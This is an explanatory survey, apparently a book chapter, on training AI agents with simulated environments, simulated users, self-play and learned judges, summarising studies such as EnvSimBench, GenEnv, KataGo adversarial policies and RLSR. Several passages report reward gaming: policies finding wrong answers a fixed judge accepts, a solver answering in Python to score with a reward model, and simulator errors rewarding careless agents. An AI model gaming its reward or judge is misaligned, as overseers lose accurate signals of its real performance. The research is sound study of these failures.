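*From Word to World* measures the simulator itself. Its authors, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), gave language models the history of a task and the agent's next action, and asked for the environment's reply and whether the task was now complete. They used five text environments:

- ALFWorld, household chores
- SciWorld, simple science experiments
- TextWorld, text adventure games
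- WebShop, a simulated online shop with real product data
- StableToolBench, calls to many kinds of software service

The team first tested large commercial models with a few examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned two small open models on recordings of GPT-4o using the environments. The training data included 40,000 trajectories for each of the first three environments, 70,000 for the shop, and 160,000 single calls for StableToolBench. The table gives the share of replies that exactly matched the real environment's, and a second measure, consistency, for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

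| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | not measured |

The researchers measure consistency by having an agent complete tasks in the simulated environment, then replaying its actions in the real one. They divide the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's usual success rate. GPT-5 normally completes 51% of WebShop tasks, but its actions from the simulated shop succeeded 31.2% of the time when replayed, a consistency of 61%. Average consistency across seven agents was 67% with the fine-tuned Qwen model and 76% with the fine-tuned Llama model.

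The shop is harder to simulate because search results depend on its catalogue, which the model cannot infer from the search terms. When Li, Wang and colleagues started each simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Most of the inconsistency had therefore come from missing facts about the products, and the model could simulate the rest of a shopping trip well. This method requires a real search for each simulation, but a search is much cheaper and safer than a purchase.

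Exact matching is a crude measure of whether a simulated reply is good enough. It counts a harmless change of wording in TextWorld as an error. But a reply that is mostly accurate can still make the agent fail. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a simulated shop page that reproduces most of the real page but leaves out the product the agent is looking for. The paper proposes checking whether the agent would take the same action after the simulated page as after the real one. *MemWM* (2026) also describes exact matching and word overlap as insufficient, and scores predictions on a structured version of the state.

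A simulator also becomes less reliable when an agent behaves differently from the one whose trajectories it was trained on. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories had a consistency of only 49% for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that often takes actions unrelated to the task. Training instead on 1,000 trajectories from each of four different agents raised consistency to 81%, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. As with robot world models trained on few failures, the problem matters most early in training, when the agent makes many mistakes.

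Trajectories from a good simulator can be as useful for training as real ones. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated trajectories did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. But under the study's standard settings, the simulator had learned from 40,000 real trajectories, so a developer would save real data only by using it to train many agents.

A simulator can also help an agent avoid mistakes it cannot undo. In another test, agents simulated a WebShop purchase before making it and bought only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, and the other six agents gained between 1 and 6 points.

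### Which updates models get wrong

A tool call often changes stored data that its reply does not mention. Cancelling a ticket may free a seat, issue a refund and add an entry to a log, while the reply just confirms the cancellation. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models keep track of such changes. For each of 400 tool calls from 167 environments, the model receives the call, the complete stored data and the tool's source code. It must write the tool's reply and list every change to the data. The researchers ran the code to obtain the correct answers.

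The seven models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They almost always predicted correctly when a call changed nothing, but none got more than 23% of the cases completely right when a call changed the data. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models on a larger follow-up set, which contained 100 calls for each number of changes.

| Changes to the stored data | Reply exactly right | Data exactly right |
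|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

Some of the low scores for replies reflect formatting, because two of the models often returned only the message without its surrounding structure. The scores for data do not fall steadily as updates get larger, since some large updates are simple. For example, most models correctly handled a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, which repeats the same change ten times and is much easier than making five unrelated changes.

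The models most often omitted newly created records, such as log entries. They did so in 68–79% of the failed calls that involved at least three changes and included new records. Other errors came from assumptions about how such systems usually work. When a call returned a piece of equipment, four models gave it the same plausible status, which appeared nowhere in the code. Four models also rejected a valid batch of wildlife sightings. Three called ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid, and the fourth reported duplicates within one minute, although the sightings were more than eleven days apart.

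All seven models remained below 25% on calls that changed data, even when they were allowed to reason before answering. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 45.3% on the whole benchmark, compared with 42.3% for the best of the large models, but got only 2% of the calls with five changes right.

These scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy. For example, one call that checks a one-time password changes five values, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five but failed because its time was 34 seconds off, an error that would rarely affect an agent. But times and other values that exist only when the code runs appear in just 23–28% of the failures with at least three changes, so they cannot explain most of those failures.

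EnvSimBench also differs from the conditions in which developers would use a simulator. Developers who have a tool's code and data can run the code instead of simulating it. A system like Simia has more freedom because it does not need to match a particular program, but it must work out the current state from the conversation alone. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state for every call, so their scores do not include errors that build up over a conversation.

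### How a lost update corrupts the reward

*Silent state drift* occurs when a simulator's replies stop reflecting an earlier action and nothing alerts the agent. Suppose a language model simulates an airline's booking system, and an airline agent has to cancel one customer's booking for seat 14C and give the seat to another passenger. The flight is otherwise full.

1. The agent cancels the booking. The simulator replies that the cancellation succeeded, just as the real system would.
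2. The agent arranges the refund and answers a question about baggage, which makes the conversation longer.
3. The agent asks which seats are free. The simulator repeats the seat map from the start of the conversation, in which 14C is taken.
4. The agent tells the passenger that the flight is full. The task has failed, and the reward is 0.

A careless agent might book 14C without checking the seat map. The simulator confirms the booking, and the reward is 1. Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts in a GRPO group check the seat map. Training then reinforces the 4 that do not, which makes the agent less likely to check. In the real system, 14C would have appeared as free and all 16 attempts would have succeeded, so training would not have discouraged checking. After many such simulator errors, the agent may stop checking and try to book seats that other people hold.

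In Simia, o4-mini both writes the replies and decides the reward. A judge that reads only the conversation is unlikely to correct a wrong reward, because the conversation contains the simulator's version of events. A coded sandbox can instead compare its final database with the intended one.

EnvSimBench suggests that lost updates are often invisible at first. For four of the seven models, 50% to 64% of the failures involving at least three changes came with a fully correct reply. An agent would have no reason to suspect a problem until a later call depended on the missing change.

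One remedy is to store the environment's data outside the language model and give the model the current version at each step, although it can still write the wrong update. Another is to have a language model write the environment as a program, as EnvScaler does. Liu and colleagues took their environments from EnvScaler. Such a program may contain bugs, but developers can test it before training begins, and a long conversation does not make it lose the record of a cancelled booking.

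### Matching tasks to the agent

A sandbox usually comes with a fixed set of tasks, and an agent learns little from those it always solves or never solves. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained a second language model to write new tasks as the agent improved. This model does not have to predict what a tool returns. It writes a task and a way to score it, and its own reward depends on how often the agent succeeds:

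reward = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is highest when p is one half, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from that value.

This target is useful in GRPO, for example. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 44% chance of containing no successes, and the agent learns nothing from such a group. At a 50% success rate, a group with only successes or only failures is extremely rare.

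During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 13.8% to between 40% and 60%, and mostly stayed there while the required answers became longer. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter agent across five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Its largest gain was on ALFWorld, from 14.2% to 54.5%, but the team scored individual steps there, and getting a step right is easier than completing a whole chore.

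To test whether the difficulty target mattered, Guo and colleagues also ran the simulator without training it to match the agent. GenEnv did 12.3% better than this version. It also slightly outperformed a fixed set of tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, even though that set was about 3.3 times the size of the original training data. The validation scores were 0.458 for GenEnv and 0.438 for the Gemini set.

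A task with a 50% success rate may not be worth learning, because an ambiguous task, or one whose reference answer is wrong half the time, can earn the simulator the same reward as a well-designed one. GenEnv's gains on separate benchmarks suggest that such tasks did not dominate its training. The reward also doesn't make the tasks resemble real requests, so developers need another source of information about what people ask for.

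### Simulated users

An agent that serves customers needs someone to talk to during training and testing. τ²-Bench uses GPT-4.1 to play the customer, so even its standard version measures how well agents serve simulated customers. Simia's and CM2's scores on the benchmark may not carry over to real customers.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists several known differences between simulated and real people. Simulated people are too similar to one another, have different cognitive biases from real people, and sometimes show abilities that real people lack. The paper also cites Seshadri and colleagues (2026) and Zhou and colleagues (2026) as evidence that simulated users differ systematically from real ones.

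Such differences could raise or lower an agent's measured success. The agent's job is easier when a simulated customer gives the booking number, the dates and the reason for the call in the first message than when a person leaves out half of this. But a simulated customer can also make the job harder by repeating a misunderstood request word for word, because a person would probably rephrase it. The gap between simulated and real success therefore probably varies with the agent and the service, so developers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

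Developers can measure the gap in an agent's success rate between real and simulated customers by giving both the same tasks. If the agent succeeds about half the time, 200 conversations of each kind give the difference a standard error of 5 percentage points. A gap of less than about 10 points could then be due to chance, so even this basic check requires hundreds of conversations with people.

Training adds another problem because the agent adapts to the customers it meets. In Simia's supervised pipeline, one model writes the customer's messages and the agent's reasoning in the same pass, so genuine misunderstandings are probably rarer than in real conversations. CM2 instead takes the customer's messages from an existing conversation. It supplies the next message only if the agent has met the essential requirements of the current turn, and otherwise ends the conversation. The messages stay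 the same whatever the agent writes, so the agent gets no practice with a customer who reacts to an unexpected answer.

Developers can also train the simulated users, as Sun and colleagues did with DITTO, an 8-billion-parameter model. DITTO first responds as the person it is simulating, and a language-model judge scores the response and explains what was unconvincing about it. DITTO then tries again with this criticism in its prompt, and GRPO trains it on both attempts. After training, it no longer needs the criticism.

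DITTO scored 0.930 and 0.713 on two benchmarks of user simulation, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.575 and 0.536. Ordinary GRPO, which lacks DITTO's written criticism, reached 0.863 and 0.683, so most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning itself. Written criticism did not help on a test of reproducing school pupils' mistakes in mathematics, where DITTO scored 0.560 and ordinary GRPO scored 0.580.

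Sun and colleagues also found that ordinary GRPO made simulated people worse at keeping secrets, and that DITTO reduced this problem. A simulated customer with this fault might volunteer information that a real one would give only when asked, and an agent trained on such customers would get little practice at asking. DITTO's training relies on a language model to judge what is human-like, and its benchmark scores do not measure whether agents trained with it serve real people better. Testing that would require a trial in which people talk to agents trained with different simulated users.

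## Self-play, and why it depends on who decides the winner

A simulated customer is useful only if it behaves like a real one, but a board-game opponent only has to play legal moves and be hard to beat, so a program can practise against a copy of itself. This self-play has produced chess and Go programs stronger than any human, without using a human opponent or teacher. The rules of these games determine who has won, and much of the research on self-play for language models concerns what can replace those rules.

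### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The network starts with random parameters, so at first these outputs are worthless. Training repeats four steps:

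1. AlphaZero searches from the current position by playing out many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has rarely tried. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
2. AlphaZero draws a move from π, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends.
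3. The rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The last step minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the result. The sum over moves, a, penalises move probabilities that differ from those produced by the search. The term with c keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

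Suppose the network gives a bishop sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it usually leads to good positions and devotes 60% of its effort to it. Training then moves the network's probability from 5% towards 60%. The next search starts from this better guess and can explore deeper continuations. The search may be wrong about the sacrifice because it relies on v. But if the side that sacrifices keeps losing, training on those results lowers v, and later searches avoid the move.

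During the search, the rules give the exact position that follows each move, so they act as a simulator with no errors. At the end of the game, they act as an exact checker of the result. A chess game inside a computer is also a real game of chess, so AlphaZero has no sim-to-real gap. In effect, it gets real feedback using very few resources. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games usefully difficult.

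AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion in total, on games generated by 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, reports that the team used almost the same settings for every game, even though shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷.

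### Conditions that fail outside games

Most practical tasks lack some of the conditions that make self-play work. Robot simulators make errors, and an agent that has sent a real email cannot take it back and try something else, as AlphaZero's search can with a move.

A greater obstacle is that no rule decides the winner. Two models could compete to design the more selective catalyst, but someone would have to make and test both designs to find out which had won, so the competition would not reduce the number of real queries. Catalysis also has no natural opponent. The aim in chess is to beat other players, but a catalyst has to work on a reaction that stays the same however good the model becomes.

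*Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum post by a self-described outsider to the field, makes a similar argument about language. A group of people left alone with a chess set would probably learn to play well, because bad strategies lose, but a group left alone with a language tends to develop a dialect, because nothing pulls it back towards how others speak. The post predicts that a language model talking to itself would drift in the same way. The argument is an analogy, not a test, and it applies less well to tasks such as programming, where a computer can check part of the work.

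### Gaps that self-play leaves in Go

In theory, idealised self-play arrives at a strategy no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that actual self-play can fall well short of this. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had been trained much as AlphaZero was, for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

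The team trained an *adversary*, a program that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo. In its search, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The adversary learned to leave a few stones inside a large area that KataGo had surrounded, then wait for KataGo to pass. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used for computer Go, the area did not count for KataGo because it still contained enemy stones. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after only 0.13% as much training as KataGo had received.

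Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The rule blocked the trick and barely affected KataGo's strength. But when they repeated the attack, a new adversary found a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Against the original KataGo searching 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

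Most amateur Go players can beat the adversary, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several other Go programs. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. Wang and colleagues also cite separate work in which an adversary beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

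The rules scored every one of these games correctly, so the checker was not at fault. Self-play trains a program on positions that it and its copy tend to reach. If neither copy ever sets up the ring attack, misjudging rings never loses a game, so training does not correct the mistake. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, but it can miss others for a very long time. A developer who needs a policy to withstand unfamiliar opponents therefore has to test it against opponents from outside the training loop, even when the rules are perfect.

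### Proposers and solvers

Self-play for language models often replaces the opponent with a source of tasks. A *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* attempts them, and both are usually the same model with different prompts. The proposer is rewarded more for tasks that the solver finds difficult, and the solver is rewarded more for good answers. Because each task is new, the system needs some way to grade the answers to it.

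Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a program interpreter for this. In one version of the task, the proposer writes a short Python program and an input, the interpreter runs it, and the solver has to predict the output. For example, if the program reverses a list and adds the first two numbers, the only correct answer for the input [3, 5, 8] is 13. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed mathematics problems that people had already solved, but here nobody has to know the answer in advance, so the supply of correctly marked questions is limited only by what the proposer can write. However, the interpreter cannot determine whether a program is worth writing.

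A code interpreter can't grade an explanation or a piece of advice, so *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model. The proposer, called the Challenger, writes a request, the solver writes several answers, and the reward model scores them. The Challenger's reward is the negative of the average score, so it earns more when the answers score lower. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages the Challenger from lowering the scores with meaningless text.

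In some experiments, the exchanges still degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. The team therefore added a quality score to the rewards of both the Challenger and the solver. The original model produced this score by grading each exchange against a seven-point checklist. The team found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

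The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, because the study counts ties separately.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO on requests from an existing dataset | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
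| GRPO on the dataset, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0% |
| GRPO on the dataset, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

Self-play did about as well as training on an existing set of requests. Adding self-play after that training helped most on open-ended conversation but made the model worse on another group of typical chatbot requests. "Data-free" refers only to the requests, since the reward model had learned from preference data. A language model also judged the final test. So although the model could write its own practice requests, the experiment still relied on outside judgments. Kuba and colleagues expect the reward model's quality to limit how far the method can go.

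In one of their examples, the Challenger's prompt was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres. The solver's answer gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. A mistake like this loses the reward only if the reward model detects it, whereas a wrong prediction of a program's output always loses the reward.

This helps explain why most of the self-play studies surveyed in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) deal with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a rule can check the answer.

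### Checking the tasks as well as the answers

An interpreter can also reject bad tasks before the solver trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this filtering matters compared with the choice of reward by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, as both proposer and solver.

In their main task, the solver predicted the output of Python programs. With the task check on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the check off, anything in a readable format entered the pool.

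The solver was trained with one of two rewards. The *grounded* reward compared its answer with the program's true output. The *agreement* reward scored each answer by the share of the solver's 16 attempts that matched it, without using the true output. The proposer's reward was the share of a further eight attempts that failed. The grounded version checked these attempts against the true output, and the agreement version checked them against an answer the proposer had supplied.

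Using Python could confuse the results, because the model has seen a lot of it before and some programs print different things on different runs. The team therefore built a second version of the task in a tiny made-up language with 15 operators, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training.

| Check on tasks | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Made-up language |
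|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own answer | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Own answer | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own answer | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | about 14% | about 53% |

Every combination of rewards worked with the check on, and every one failed in Python with it off. In the third row, the interpreter graded no answers during training, but it still determined which tasks the solver could learn from, and that was enough for training to work. The gains in the made-up language are less certain than those in Python because the test had only 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The fall to 18% is far too large to be chance.

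The two solver rewards failed in different ways. Under the agreement reward, if 10 of the 16 attempts answer 4 and the other 6 answer 5, each attempt that answers 4 gets a reward of 0.625 and each that answers 5 gets 0.375. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, so training makes the answer 4 more common whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 attempts agree, each gets the maximum reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward can't correct a shared mistake. Without the check, the solver's attempts agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, and almost none were correct.

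The grounded reward failed in Python because the proposer filled the pool with programs that had no single correct output. Some depended on an internal ordering that changes between runs, and others depended on how Python displays decimals. A solver can reason correctly about such a program and still get no reward. This could not happen in the made-up language, where the solver with a grounded reward stayed near its starting accuracy.

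Pu and colleagues also found a *grounded proposer paradox*. With the check off and the agreement reward in use, a proposer that had access to true outputs made the solver collapse faster in Python. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could more easily settle on the same answer. However, they also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, which seems to conflict with that explanation. The final scores do not show a lasting disadvantage, because in the made-up language the solver with the grounded proposer did better, at 38% against 18%. The paradox therefore concerns how fast the solver collapsed, and its cause is uncertain. With the check on, the same pair of rewards worked well.

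In a further experiment, the team let some of the failed Python tasks through, using the agreement reward and the proposer's own answers. Letting in 5% of them widened the gap between agreement and true accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test problems hardly changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were let in, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over several kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse.

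Mathematical results for fixed sets of tasks predict that a model can still learn whenever the checker is better than chance. This checker was better than chance at every setting except the one that admitted all the failed tasks. In self-play, however, the bad tasks also train the proposer, which then writes more of them. Another run started with the strict check, then began letting in 5% of failed tasks after 150 steps. Its accuracy later fell to 42%, although the run that had let in 5% from the start showed no such fall. The exact thresholds may therefore vary a good deal between runs.

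Even with the strict check, the solver eventually stopped learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks qualified for the pool, and the solver had used up the earlier ones. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside, and Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that this would help. Yu's team asked language models to write requests and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4 12.0, whereas the best method that drew on an existing collection of tasks scored 29.1. Yu and colleagues also report that two mathematics models improved for three rounds of training on answers they had labelled themselves, then gained little or got worse.

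### Training on a model's own outputs

*Model collapse* is a more general risk, in which models get worse as they train on text or images generated by earlier models. Rare material tends to disappear first. If a phrase appears in one of every thousand sentences and the next model learns from 1,000 generated sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that copies the frequencies in its training data will then never produce the phrase, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

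Fresh real data can prevent this. Suppose a model estimates a single number from a fixed quantity of data in each round. A share q of the data comes from the real source and the model's previous version generates the rest. If sampling adds an error with variance σ² each time, the variance V of the total error changes as follows:

new V = (1 − q)² × old V + σ²

V settles at about 1.3σ² when half the data is real and at about 5.3σ² when a tenth is real. With no real data, V grows by σ² every round, so after 100 rounds it is about 100 times the variance for a model trained once on real data.

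*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to many models that learn from one another. In the paper, a source is stable if it does not change, as with natural data or a model that has stopped training. A group of models that learn only from one another will collapse. Any model that keeps taking a fixed share of its data from such a group will also collapse, even if the rest is mostly real, because the group's errors grow without limit. But a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if all that data traces back to stable sources.

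These proofs cover linear regression and related statistical methods over an unlimited number of rounds, so they do not predict when a large language model would fail. A stable source can also be wrong, since freezing a model stops its errors from growing but does not correct existing ones.

Another difficulty is that a model may not recognise its own outputs when it sees them again. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies this as a game between a generator and an opponent. The opponent secretly picks a language and reveals valid sentences from it, but may also repeat anything the generator has produced, including mistakes. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid sentences that it has not yet seen.

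If one fixed number of examples is enough for every language the opponent could choose, the generator can still succeed despite the repeated outputs. It can limit what it produces at the beginning and ignore any sentence that matches its earlier outputs. If the number of examples needed depends on the language, in some cases the generator can succeed only without the repeats, because it cannot tell whether a sentence that matches an earlier output is evidence about the language or just a repeat.

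Self-play with an exact checker largely avoids this problem because the checker adds something the model did not produce. AlphaZero trains on its own games, but the rules determine who wins each one. The model in the third row of the table above trained on its own programs and majority answers, but only after the interpreter had removed the invalid programs.

### What self-play can teach without any natural data

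The experiments with language models so far all began with a model already trained on a great deal of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead began with two networks with random weights. A *generator* writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). A *learner* trains by predicting each next byte. Every program runs and produces output, so each prediction can be checked against the actual next byte.

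The harder problem is deciding which programs deserve a reward. If the generator earned more for sequences that the learner found difficult, it could simply produce random bytes, which nobody can learn to predict. Cowsik and colleagues reward *learning progress* instead:

reward = |g · (P Δθ)|

The gradient g shows how error on the new sequence depends on each of the learner's parameters. Δθ is the change in those parameters since the midpoint of training so far, and P contains a scaling factor for each parameter, taken from the training procedure. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

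Suppose a learner has two parameters, both scaling factors are 1, and the parameters have changed by (2, 0). The generator's reward for a sequence with gradient (0.5, 0.1) is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 1. Its reward for a sequence the learner has mastered is almost zero, because the gradient is close to (0, 0). Random bytes might produce a large gradient, such as (0, 3), but the reward is still zero because the learner has made no lasting progress in that direction. The generator therefore gets the largest rewards for sequences that are still unfamiliar but build on something the learner has been able to learn.

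The generator discovered programs that produce the Fibonacci numbers, powers of three, and quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million programs drawn at random. The team then tested the learner on real data without further training. Its predictions of text, images, speech, melodies and DNA improved steadily with more self-play. Training on random programs from the same programming language improved them much more slowly, so the choice of programs mattered. Training on artificial grammars, which resemble the structure of human language, worked better for text and computer code but worse for images, music and speech.

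The team fitted the learner's error on each kind of data with the formula error = E + A × C⁻ᵇ, where C is the amount of computing and b determines how fast the error falls towards its lower limit, E.

| Data | b for self-play | Published values of b for training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

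For text, ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the error above the floor. The exponent b measures only how fast the error falls as compute increases, so a self-play learner with a high b can still predict English worse than a model trained on real text, which can reach a much lower floor.

The learner learns to find patterns. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse a new string or look up an item's pair with nearly 100% accuracy. It also learned to add numbers from examples. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that copying, repetition and nesting occur in many kinds of data, which would explain why practice on programs helps with photographs. They distinguish this general structure from *contingent information*, such as the vocabulary of English or the properties of a particular material. Self-play cannot supply contingent information, and they do not propose self-play as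 a replacement for natural data.

The "zero data" claim needs a small qualification, because the team used real text and DNA to choose training settings, though not to train the models. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Self-play could still be useful as preparation. The team trained a 24-million-parameter model on real data, starting either from random parameters or from the self-play learner. The prepared model finished training after 421 million tokens (here, single bytes) instead of 588 million for images, and 320 million instead of 496 million for audio. That is 28% and 35% fewer, not counting the self-play itself. But the image and audio collections each contained only about 150 million tokens, so both models trained on the same data several times. Preparation reduced the number of passes through the data, but the experiment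 doesn't show that the model needed fewer images or recordings. The difference in accuracy between the two models was also much smaller by the end of training.

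## Learned judges and the errors they share with the models they grade

Developers usually use a second model to judge summaries, advice and other writing that no rule can score. Its verdicts are less trustworthy if it makes the same mistakes as the model being trained.

### How developers build a judge

A reward model usually starts from pairs of answers. People, or another model, read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then takes a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, R, and trains it to give the chosen answer the higher number. The standard objective, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

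loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here σ(d) is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers an answer that scores d points more than its rival. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a 1-point lead and 95% for a 3-point lead. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B, so training changes the scores much more after a wrong prediction. If three labellers in four prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A leads by 1.1 points.

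The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 means only that an answer is probably better than one that scores 3, not that it is good. This is enough for GRPO, which compares answers to the same question. But the reward model will also use any feature that helps predict the labels. If labellers tend to choose the longer of two equally correct answers, length will raise the score.

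Developers with other kinds of labels can train the model to predict whether an answer is right or what numerical rating it would receive. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, which shows where the reasoning went wrong but requires labels for every step.

A developer can also skip this training and prompt an ordinary language model to grade an answer or choose between two. A program then extracts the verdict from the model's text. Some systems ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the score, which is finer than the word alone.

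A rubric lists what the judge should look for, so an expert can use it to supply knowledge the judge may lack. For *EuroExec*, a test of business advice, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 experts write 413 questions from their professional experience, each with a checklist of five to ten requirements. A good plan for dismissing staff in Germany, for example, may need a step for consulting the works council, which a judge without the checklist might overlook. Language models can write rubrics too, but Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that a rubric missing an important requirement can produce a misleading score even when the judge's explanation reads well.

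Many judges also write an analysis before giving a verdict, which lets them check a calculation or compare an answer with each requirement in turn. In some direct comparisons on reasoning tasks, judges that write a critique picked the better answer more often than reward models that were built from the same language model but output only a score. Judges that write critiques are slower and cost more to run, which matters when training needs millions of scores.

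### When judging is easier than producing

A judge does not always need to be able to do the task it grades. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 7 × 3 − 2 = 19. Similarly, integrating x cos x requires a method, but a judge can check the answer x sin x + cos x just by differentiating it and seeing whether the result is x cos x.

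In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used this difference to train a model without an answer key, a method also known as RLSR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, and a fixed copy of the same model judged whether each answer was right. On Countdown, training with this judge improved performance by about 20% over the starting model, about as much as training with a program that checked the arithmetic.

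That result depended on the judge's instructions. The team tried four prompts, and with three of them the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward no longer matched its true performance. Only the most explicit prompt prevented this throughout training. The team used the checking program to measure the judge's mistakes. Without such a program, a developer would have found it much harder to tell which prompt worked.

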